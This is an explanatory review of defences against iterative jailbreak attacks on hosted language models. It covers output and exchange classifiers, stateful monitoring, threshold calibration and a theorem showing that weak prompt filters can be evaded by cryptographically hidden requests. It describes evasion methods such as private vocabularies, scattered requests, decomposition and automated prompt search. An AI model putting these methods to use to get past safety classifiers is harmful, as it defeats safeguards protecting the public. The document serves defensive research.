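# Defences against iterative refinement attacks on language models: output monitoring, multi-model checks and their weaknesses

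## What iterative refinement attacks are and where they leave evidence

Companies that offer a large language model to the public train it to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Many also run separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's replies. A jailbreak is an input that gets around the model's training or these screening programs to obtain forbidden output. An attacker whose attempt fails can look at the refusal, change the wording or the plan, and try again. An iterative refinement attack is an attempt to get forbidden output through many related queries, each shaped by the replies to earlier ones.

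Iterative refinement attacks differ from other jailbreaks because the attacker shapes each new prompt around the target's earlier responses. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, call an attack dynamic if the attacker queries the live target, looks at the outcome and adapts, and static if the attacker fixed every prompt beforehand, even across several turns. Dynamic attacks cost more to run, but they can still make progress against the best-defended models, where static ones tend to stall. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, wrote that existing defences did nothing to disrupt the cycle of trial and error.

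### Three forms

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews jailbreaks that take more than one query and sorts 45 published methods by how the attacker spreads the harmful purpose over the interaction. For a defender, these categories reduce to three forms.

In an automated search, a program (often a second language model) keeps the forbidden goal fixed and rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Some searches run several lines of attempts in parallel and carry what works from one to another. A gradual conversation opens with something innocent, and each later request looks reasonable given the ones before it, so there may be no single offending message. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits the task into requests that each look harmless, sometimes sends them in separate sessions, and puts the answers together elsewhere. Real methods mix these approaches, and Li and colleagues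 gave many of theirs more than one label.

### What the attacker sees, and what runs out

An attacker targeting a hosted model normally has black-box access, which means they can send queries and see replies or blocks but nothing inside the system. A full reply can show how close an attempt came and which part of it prompted a refusal, while a bare "blocked" or "allowed" gives one bit per query. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker gets only that one bit and can spread queries over many accounts. Its searches against an ordinary filter still succeeded on roughly four goals in five, with budgets of 9,600 queries per goal for one method and 250,000 for another.

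Attackers are limited by queries, accounts, time and money, and money is often the least restrictive limit. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated search that received only block-or-pass results beat two of the strongest deployed classifiers for about $210 and $330. However, it needed 660,000 to 800,000 queries from accounts exempt from bans. An attacker without that exemption would have to keep finding new accounts.

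The time an attack takes varies widely between systems. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the same institute, reported that the work needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although his team eventually broke every system it tested. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives costs for static attacks only. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak, one strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain, cost about $58 for the weakest of four commercial models. The testers found none for the two strongest, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

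### Why repetition beats a good filter

If a filter catches 99.9% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

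| Filter catches | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Each extra nine in a filter's catch rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, only multiplies the number of tries an attacker needs by ten. To limit the chance that any of 660,000 independent tries succeeds to 1%, a filter could miss no more than about one attempt in 66 million.

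Repeating a harmful request can work even when the attacker doesn't change the wording. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, in their original wording. None succeeded in the baseline test. When the researchers asked for 100 answers to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, half of the requests produced at least one answer that their stricter judge counted as harmful. That figure does not carry over to current models, but they too can refuse a request once and answer it on another attempt.

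These results are attack success rates, meaning the share of forbidden goals that an attack achieves within its query budget. The rate counts goals, not individual tries, and means little without the budget. It also depends heavily on how success is judged. In the same study, attacks using rarely spoken languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases if any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, and in 2.7% if another model had to find the answer specific and convincing. On one of the models, most of the final answers only translated the request.

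Real tries are not independent, which can either slow the attacker down or help them. Differences in difficulty between goals slow the attacker down. Suppose a filter never misses on half of the forbidden goals and misses one try in 500 on the other half. Its average miss rate is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries per goal the attacker has achieved about 43% of the goals, compared with 63% if the miss rate were the same for every goal. More tries can never raise that figure above 50%. Near-copies of a prompt also tend to fail together, so a thousand of them are less likely to succeed than a thousand different ideas.

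In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled repeated sampling by letting the chance of success vary between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of goals the attack has not achieved after N tries then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), a power law, rather than exponentially, as it would if every goal had the same chance of success. They found α below 1 for common attacks, which means that doubling the tries achieves fewer than half of the remaining goals. Even with this slower decline, a low success rate on the first try is no reason for confidence, since one attack in their tests started out behind another and had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

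Learning from feedback can reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. If feedback raises the chance of success per try from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the attacker needs 100 tries instead of 1,000 to reach a 63% chance of success. The FAR.AI test gives some idea of how much informed choice helps. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the chosen ones (77%) were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The tester drew on past experience and not on the target's replies, so the gap reflects prior knowledge and excludes any gain from live feedback. In controlled comparisons of multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues similarly found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the steps than on the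 number of queries or the length of the conversation.

So the 63% figure probably makes the defence look too weak against an attacker who repeats blindly and too strong against one who learns, as an iterative refinement attacker does by definition.

### Blocking a query and stopping a campaign

Two more measures describe the defence. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it blocks, and recall is the share of harmful traffic, or of attack campaigns, that it catches. The choice of unit for recall matters a good deal. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) counts a campaign as caught once the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. By that count, the 99.9% filter has a campaign recall of practically 100% against an attacker with 1,000 tries, even though the attacker gets through 63% of the time. The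 paper also records how many turns the attacker gets before the first flag, which is needed to judge a monitor too.

The gap between the two numbers depends on what happens after a block. The 63% assumes that the attacker can have about 999 requests blocked without any consequences. If the provider instead closed an account at its first block, an attacker with ten accounts would succeed about 1% of the time against the same filter. No large service can be quite that strict, because the filter also blocks harmless users, who would lose their accounts too. But the failed tries are evidence, and a defence that discards them loses most of its information about the attacker.

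### Where the evidence appears

The narrowest place to look for evidence is a single answer. A useful attack has to produce forbidden material in some form, and a monitor that reads only the answer is not exposed to the persuasive framing in the prompt. However, an answer can be hard to interpret by itself. A list of quantities and temperatures could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, and often only the prompt shows which. The next place to look is therefore the answer together with its prompt.

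A gradual conversation can pass both of these checks at every step, because its purpose shows only in how the messages progress. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests whether including earlier messages helps a detector judge multi-turn conversations. The detector flagged a conversation if it flagged any turn in it. When it scored each user message alone, it flagged 51% of the harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of the harmful ones. When it scored each message together with the user's earlier ones, those figures fell to 22% and 4.2%. The false alarm rate for messages scored alone was probably so high in part because a harmless user who sends many messages gives the detector many chances to be wrong. A service that blocked 22% of harmless conversations would still lose its users. The test also replayed fixed conversations, so no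 attacker could react to the detector.

The widest place an attack leaves evidence is the group of similar queries across conversations and accounts. A stateless monitor judges each query or conversation alone, while a stateful monitor also uses earlier queries, from one user or many. Sabolić and colleagues write the stateless verdict on query x_t as C(x_t) and the stateful one as C(x_t, S_{t−1}), where S is a running record that the monitor updates after every query. By their definition, a monitor that reads a whole conversation but keeps no record of it afterwards is still stateless.

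Li and colleagues list most of the simpler automated search methods as visible in a single turn, since every rewritten prompt still carries the whole forbidden goal. That holds as long as the monitor can recognise the goal despite the wording, but the search is designed to find wording that hides it. Once the search succeeds, the remaining evidence is the long run of near-identical prompts that led there. When Sabolić and colleagues added a monitor that groups similar queries and judges each group, the success rate of two unmodified searches fell from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. Searches redesigned to evade the grouping got through again, so the result holds for attackers who do not know about the grouping or do not adapt to it.

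Decomposition attacks also leave their evidence in the group of requests, but it is harder to detect because the requests need not resemble one another. Brown and colleagues built such an attack for computer-security tasks, and a standard monitor caught it about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

Defences can be arranged in the same order, by how much text they examine. Output classifiers examine the answer, and some also examine its prompt. Other monitors follow the conversation, and stateful ones compare users. Wider monitoring catches attacks that narrower monitoring cannot, but it requires the provider to store and process more of innocent users' text.

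### Where these defences can exist

All of this requires someone between the user and the model. A provider that runs a model as a service can screen answers, keep records and close accounts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without a monitor, and the only safeguards left are those trained into the model.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests carried out for FAR.AI in May 2026 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three attacks that require no machine-learning expertise succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain. They took between 15 and 150 minutes of effort, and the quickest was a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for the previous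 model and still worked unchanged. The same fixed text worked for request after request, so an attacker had little left to refine.

The testers used DeepSeek's own paid interface, where the company could screen requests and answers, but whatever screening it ran did not stop them. A company that hosts a model can add these defences, but it still has to put them in place. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability and gave detailed answers, the sort of output that a separate monitor has the best chance of catching. The developer cannot monitor or patch copies that people have already downloaded.

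Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but had no power to revise, found that adaptive jailbreaks cut this later version's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails improved the model's robustness by 18 to 47 points, most of all on biological risks. Someone who runs the published weights at home gets none of that improvement unless they install their own guardrails.

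## Choosing what the output classifier reads

A provider that hosts its own model can screen the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both together. The screening is usually done by a guard model, a separate language model trained or instructed to classify text as harmful or harmless. The other text a guard model receives affects how hard it is for an attacker to find wording that it misclassifies. Much of the public evidence on this choice comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers first built separate classifiers for prompts and answers, then replaced them with one that reads both together.

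### From a written list to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers. The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In the published example, which concerns chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up production. The permitted content includes common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make a fake identity card, which this classifier leaves to other safeguards.

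The researchers then turn the list into training data. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and a second model removes any refusals. Other programs create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Another model generates new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text from contractors rather than customers' conversations. Finally, they fine-tune a language model on all of this, continuing its training until it predicts the labels.

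When a new threat appears, the developer can adapt the classifier quickly by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks. In tests at a fixed false-positive rate, Sharma and colleagues generally caught more attacks with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation. They advise checking that each invented jailbreak works on an unprotected model, because weak examples can make the classifier worse.

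The list's permitted categories deserve as much work as its forbidden ones. A classifier that has seen only dangerous chemistry and everyday chat may learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found that a clearer and fuller list of harmless categories reduced false positives, and they expanded theirs considerably after their first attempt.

### Stopping an answer partway

Chat services show an answer as the model writes it, and users would notice the delay if a classifier held it back until the end. The answer classifier therefore estimates after each token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, based on the text so far. If this score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

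To train such a classifier, the researchers give every beginning of an answer the label of the whole. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises the sum

Σ BCE(y, p_t), for t = 1 to T,

where p_t is the estimated probability of harm after t tokens. BCE, short for binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. A second term, which rewards the classifier for predicting the next token, keeps the training stable.

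The same innocent opening sentence may begin one harmful answer and many harmless ones, yet the training labels it harmful in the first case and harmless in the others. The simple sum also does not account for the system's inability to undo a decision to stop an answer. Sharma and colleagues dealt with this second problem by gradually replacing p_t, over the first three quarters of training, with the highest score reached so far in the answer. By the end of training, the classifier is learning from the same score that will trigger a block in use.

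Even when the system stops an answer, the user may already have seen harmful information. The researchers checked this on about 10,000 answers from jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. Another language model examined what a user would have seen before each stop, and judged that 117 of the cut-off answers, or 1.17% of all attempts, had already revealed harmful information. Adding these to the 3.3% that the system never blocked gives a failure rate of about 4.5%, so a test that scores only complete answers would have understated the failures by about a quarter.

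The code that acts on the classifier's decisions also needs testing. In an earlier trial, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### What the first generation achieved

That trial was a round of red-teaming, meaning paid or invited attempts to break a defence to measure and improve it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Each had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which is too high a rate for commercial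 use.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer permitted list and recalibrated thresholds. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more compute. Refusals rose more for users with chemistry questions. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in an automated test set from 86% to 4.4%. The human red-teamers had attacked the prototype, so the strong red-teaming result and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Anthropic has since reported that a participant in one of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for breaking a system, found a universal jailbreak.

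As of late 2026, these numbers are out of date, because Anthropic's later classifiers refuse less and use far less compute. The training method is less dated, but Anthropic has replaced the arrangement in which one classifier read only the prompt and another read only the answer.

### Prompt, answer or both

A classifier that reads the prompt can stop an attack before the model has written anything, which saves the compute needed to generate an answer. But it has to predict how the model would respond, using only text the attacker wrote.

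A classifier that reads the answer is less affected by new tricks in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues tested theirs on types of jailbreak left out of its training data, and it did better on these than on the familiar types. They suggest that an unfamiliar prompt often still leads to a familiar kind of answer, and that the new jailbreaks had damaged the model's answers, which then looked odd and were easier to catch.

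When a sample of the red-teamers' prompts was tested against different parts of the prototype, about 14% succeeded against the model's own safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, because many participants had changed their questions so much that they no longer asked for anything dangerous. The prototype's classifiers also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test supports using both but doesn't show how much each would catch at a tolerable refusal rate.

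The answer classifier reads the answer without the prompt, so an attacker can evade it by making the answer ambiguous. If the prompt sets up a private vocabulary, for example, the answer can appear harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. In further testing of its first-generation classifiers, Anthropic found attacks of this type, as well as attacks that scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer prompt, where the prompt classifier missed it. In both cases, recognising the harm required reading the prompt and answer together, which neither classifier did.

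The designers partly foresaw this and trained the prompt classifier to block any attempt to arrange a code with the model, because they knew the answer classifier could not read one. But this made the second check depend on the first. If the prompt classifier missed such an attempt, the answer classifier would also miss any harmful content written in the code.

In an earlier study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from helping anyone build a bomb, a problem they chose for its narrow scope. They compared output classifiers, which read only the answer, with transcript classifiers, which read the prompt and the answer. Their own transcript classifier was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instructed to work through a checklist and block the answer if any item looked suspicious. It held up better than the existing defences they tested. Participants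 in a public challenge still found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used these to improve the instructions. Later, one of 321 previously published jailbreaks beat the classifier consistently.

The extra text is probably not the only factor, because a capable classifier that sees only the answer can evidently outperform a weaker one that reads the whole transcript, at least on some attacks. In the same study, Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta that reads the whole transcript. Both did worse than three answer-only classifiers against an automated search that rewrote prompts. The strongest of those three, also built on GPT-4o, withstood three of the four types of attack tried on it. It failed completely on the fourth, in which text inside the answer misled the classifier about what it was supposed to judge.

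### The exchange classifier and its test

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) proposed replacing the two separate readers with an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first judges the prompt alone, as before. Then, as the model writes, the classifier judges each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. The system reuses its stored processing of the prompt, so it doesn't have to read the prompt again for every batch.

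Reading the prompt and the answer together should help against both weaknesses. A private vocabulary is easier to recognise next to the text that defines it. A scattered request often becomes visible once the model starts to answer, because the model has to put the pieces together. The researchers showed the answers as well as the prompts to their existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, without training it specially for the new task.

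The researchers compared the arrangements by giving red-teamers eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if other language models, using a marking scheme, judged that it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that got such answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The researchers set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that neither could do better simply by blocking more.

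| | Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported hours to find one | 27 on average | 100 |
| Refusals on live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

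Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier less than half as often per query. One side of the comparison includes only two events, so chance could have affected the result considerably. Participants estimated their own hours, and the 100-hour figure refers to a single attack.

The two systems also differed in model size. The older one used a smaller model to read answers, while the exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 for everything, which is why it used 50% more compute. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers catch more, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model. Testing an answer-only classifier with the same model size and compute budget would settle this, but Cunningham and colleagues did not run that test.

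The protected models also differed. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded the more capable Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work showed that the strength of the classifier largely determines the strength of the system. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a more capable model may be better at refusing by itself but also better at following complicated instructions to disguise an answer.

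Despite these doubts, the result favours reading the answer with its prompt. There is a clear reason why the extra text should help, and the measured difference is in the expected direction. The exchange classifier also refused about half as many queries as the older system in its first week on live traffic, which is evidence against the worry that a classifier given more text will refuse more.

The extra compute is a more serious objection, although the 50% increase applies only to the classifiers. If the older pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 measurements, an exchange classifier would add roughly 36%. Anthropic has since cut its overhead to about 1% by using a lightweight probe to select exchanges for the larger classifier.

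A classifier that reads the prompt is exposed to anything the attacker put there to confuse it, and the comparison did not measure this effect separately. Cunningham and colleagues note that a provider could run an answer-only classifier alongside the exchange classifier as a second line of defence. They did not test the two together, so how much the second classifier would help is unknown.

### What disguise costs the attacker

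Disguising an answer makes extra work for the model and can lower the answer's quality. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer.

The lower score overstates how much ability the model kept, because GPQA questions have four options and blind guessing would score 25%. The model kept about half of its above-chance accuracy under one attack and about 15% under the other.

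Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. They defined the jailbreak tax as

(accuracy without the safeguard − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without the safeguard,

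counting only the questions that the jailbroken model actually answered. By this formula, the two disguises cost Claude Opus 4 about 34% and 56%. In the tests by Nikolić and colleagues the tax ran from almost nothing to 92%, even among attacks that got past the refusals equally often. The heaviest losses came from automated searches that rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and many of the answers they obtained were wrong.

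Wrong answers matter most to an attacker without expert knowledge, who cannot tell which ones they are. They also add up when a task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed one gives 50%. If classifiers leave the attacker with full detail only 60% of the time, and half detail otherwise, the average chance per step is

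0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 60% to about 7%. These figures are based on the assumptions that every step is independent and that nobody goes back to correct a mistake. A persistent attacker would go back, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

A defender has reasons not to count the jailbreak tax as a layer of protection. The GPQA figures don't show how large the tax is for the private vocabularies that motivated the exchange classifier, because neither of the two attacks used a disguise that a reader could understand only with the prompt. The gap between 49% and 32.3% also shows how much the tax varies from one disguise to another, and an attacker who refines an attack can look for a disguise with a low tax.

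The second problem is that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, assuming that a real attacker would also look for the best way to ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues did not find that larger models lost less accuracy among the older models they tested, but that finding no longer holds for the strongest models.

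Much of the difference arose because Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so Haiku 4.5 could not answer questions written in them.

Some of the tax remains, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed memory. In a preliminary experiment with a multi-step agentic task, the tax was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training. The elaborate encodings that often got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier typically reduced the model's ability by about a third. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that needed hundreds of thousands of queries, got past the same classifier on 92 to 100% of 25 harmful prompts and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%.

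Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and most of their 28 jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers. The average capability loss therefore describes jailbreaks in general, not the few that work. They advise developers not to rely on lost capability when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right particularly for a defence against iterative attackers, because they search for an attack that passes the classifier and keeps the answer intact.

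### What a weaker filter cannot do

Classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, since few providers would pay to run a second large model on every message. In July 2025, Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power limits what filters can guarantee.

Their main theorem is about filters that read only the prompt. For any program that writes innocent prompts, and can write very many different ones, there exist a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for that model such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell them apart from the innocent ones. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) restates the theorem and applies the idea to prompt filters in real products.

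The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computing to solve, however many machines work on them. In the classic version, the solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes, p and q. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r again and again, t times in a row. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can shorten the exponent first, by taking its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), so they get the answer almost immediately. Cryptographers believe that no general shortcut exists, but nobody has proved it, and the theorem holds only if they are right.

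The argument then goes as follows.

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the result looks like a string of random bits.
2. A language model makes a random choice at each word, and a string of random bits can supply those choices. The attacker uses the disguised request as the random bits for the program that writes innocent prompts. What comes out is an ordinary-looking prompt.
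3. The target model knows that program and can work backwards from the wording of the prompt to the bits. It spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter is too fast to have solved the puzzle. If it could still tell these prompts from innocent ones, it could also tell a locked puzzle from random bits, which contradicts the assumption.

Such a filter can block the harmful prompts only by blocking the innocent ones at almost the same rate.

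Two further theorems apply only when the model is working with the attacker and either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key of its own. In both cases, filters fail even with much more computing power. Ball and colleagues also showed that filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them face a related limit.

The theorem proves that some model exists for which prompt filtering fails, and Ball and colleagues built that model for the purpose. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary attacker of a commercial chatbot has to use the model that the company trained, and the theorem gives no reason to think that this model would search the wording of an innocent prompt for hidden bits. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore broader than the result. The theorem also does not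 establish how many tries an attack takes or what share of attacks a given filter will catch, and a defender needs both numbers.

The main theorem also assumes a filter that doesn't read the answer. Once the constructed model has decrypted the request and replied in plain language, a classifier that reads the reply has access to its content. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for filters that read both the prompt and the answer, as an exchange classifier does, and it holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But it depends on an unusual definition of harm. An imaginary judge, which neither the model nor the filter can consult, decides which answers are harmful by solving a puzzle that neither can solve. This definition suits answers whose consequences nobody can work out beforehand, such as a complicated business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect, but it suits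 weapon instructions poorly because a specialist can recognise those by reading them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

They reply that cryptographers have faced the same charge of artificiality before. In 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a type of flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The ciphers that Opus 4.5 could read and Haiku 4.5 could not are a modest real example of the same imbalance, and they require no special mathematics. Anthropic's exchange classifier was a version of Haiku monitoring a version of Opus. The important difference is that a classifier can block a cipher without understanding it, because a cipher looks strange, whereas the prompts in the theorem look like any others.

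For someone building a defence, the theorem is mainly a reason not to rely on a lightweight prompt filter alone, or promise that a small external filter will catch everything. It applies only to filters that are much weaker than the model and have no access to its internals. A linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the protected model's internal activations, falls outside those conditions because it can use the work the model has already done to interpret the prompt. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees that such a probe will succeed.

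## Setting thresholds and keeping monitoring affordable

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the provider sets the threshold score at which the system stops an answer. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless users. The right threshold depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so training the classifier doesn't settle it.

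### Calibrating on harmless traffic

Developers usually choose a threshold by running the classifier over a large collection of ordinary, harmless conversations, recording the highest score each one reaches, and picking a value that only a small fraction exceed. They then measure recall on known attacks at that threshold.

The collection of harmless conversations has to be large. In a sample of 5,000, a 0.1% false alarm rate means five expected false alarms, but chance could easily make it three or eight. Measuring a rate of 0.05% with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 100 false alarms, which requires about 200,000 harmless conversations.

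The data used to set a threshold also has to resemble the service's own traffic. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the two systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. A service with many chemists among its customers could instead see more refusals than intended. A provider can check by running a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic but blocks nothing.

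### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Each day it produces

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms and

0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000 false ones.

Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms are real, or roughly 2%. In general, if a share π of the traffic is harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

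rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Better recall hardly helps here. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.005%, would raise that figure to 16%. The proportion of exchanges that are harmful matters just as much. If 10,000 of the day's exchanges were harmful, about 66% of the original classifier's alarms would be real.

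A provider can accept that only 2% of alarms come from attackers if an alarm only interrupts one answer. Closing an account at every alarm would lock out about 50 innocent users for each attacker.

False alarms also add up for individual users. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.05% of messages and the errors are spread evenly across users, someone who sends 50 messages a day for a month has a 53% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on people who work in biology, chemistry or computer security, so a few users see many wrongful blocks while most never see any.

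### What moving the threshold costs

Researchers at Google DeepMind put explicit weights on the two kinds of mistake. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose the threshold that minimised

50 × (share of ordinary prompts flagged) + 5 × (share of attacks missed).

These weights count the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the missed attack rate. But because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, each missed attack still counts for more than each false alarm. At the harmful share in the example above, one in 100,000, a single missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. A developer who sets such weights without estimating the harmful share doesn't know how many false alarms they are equating with one missed attack.

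OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the trade-off between missing harmful requests and refusing benign ones in deployed systems. In a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%. Misses fell by about half, and wrongful refusals rose nearly fivefold. The test counts refusals by the model itself as well as blocks by monitors, so the difference may not be due to thresholds alone.

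In August 2026, Anthropic instead cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone make a weapon. This suggests Anthropic at least partly redrew the forbidden categories, which is often a better remedy than raising one threshold for everything.

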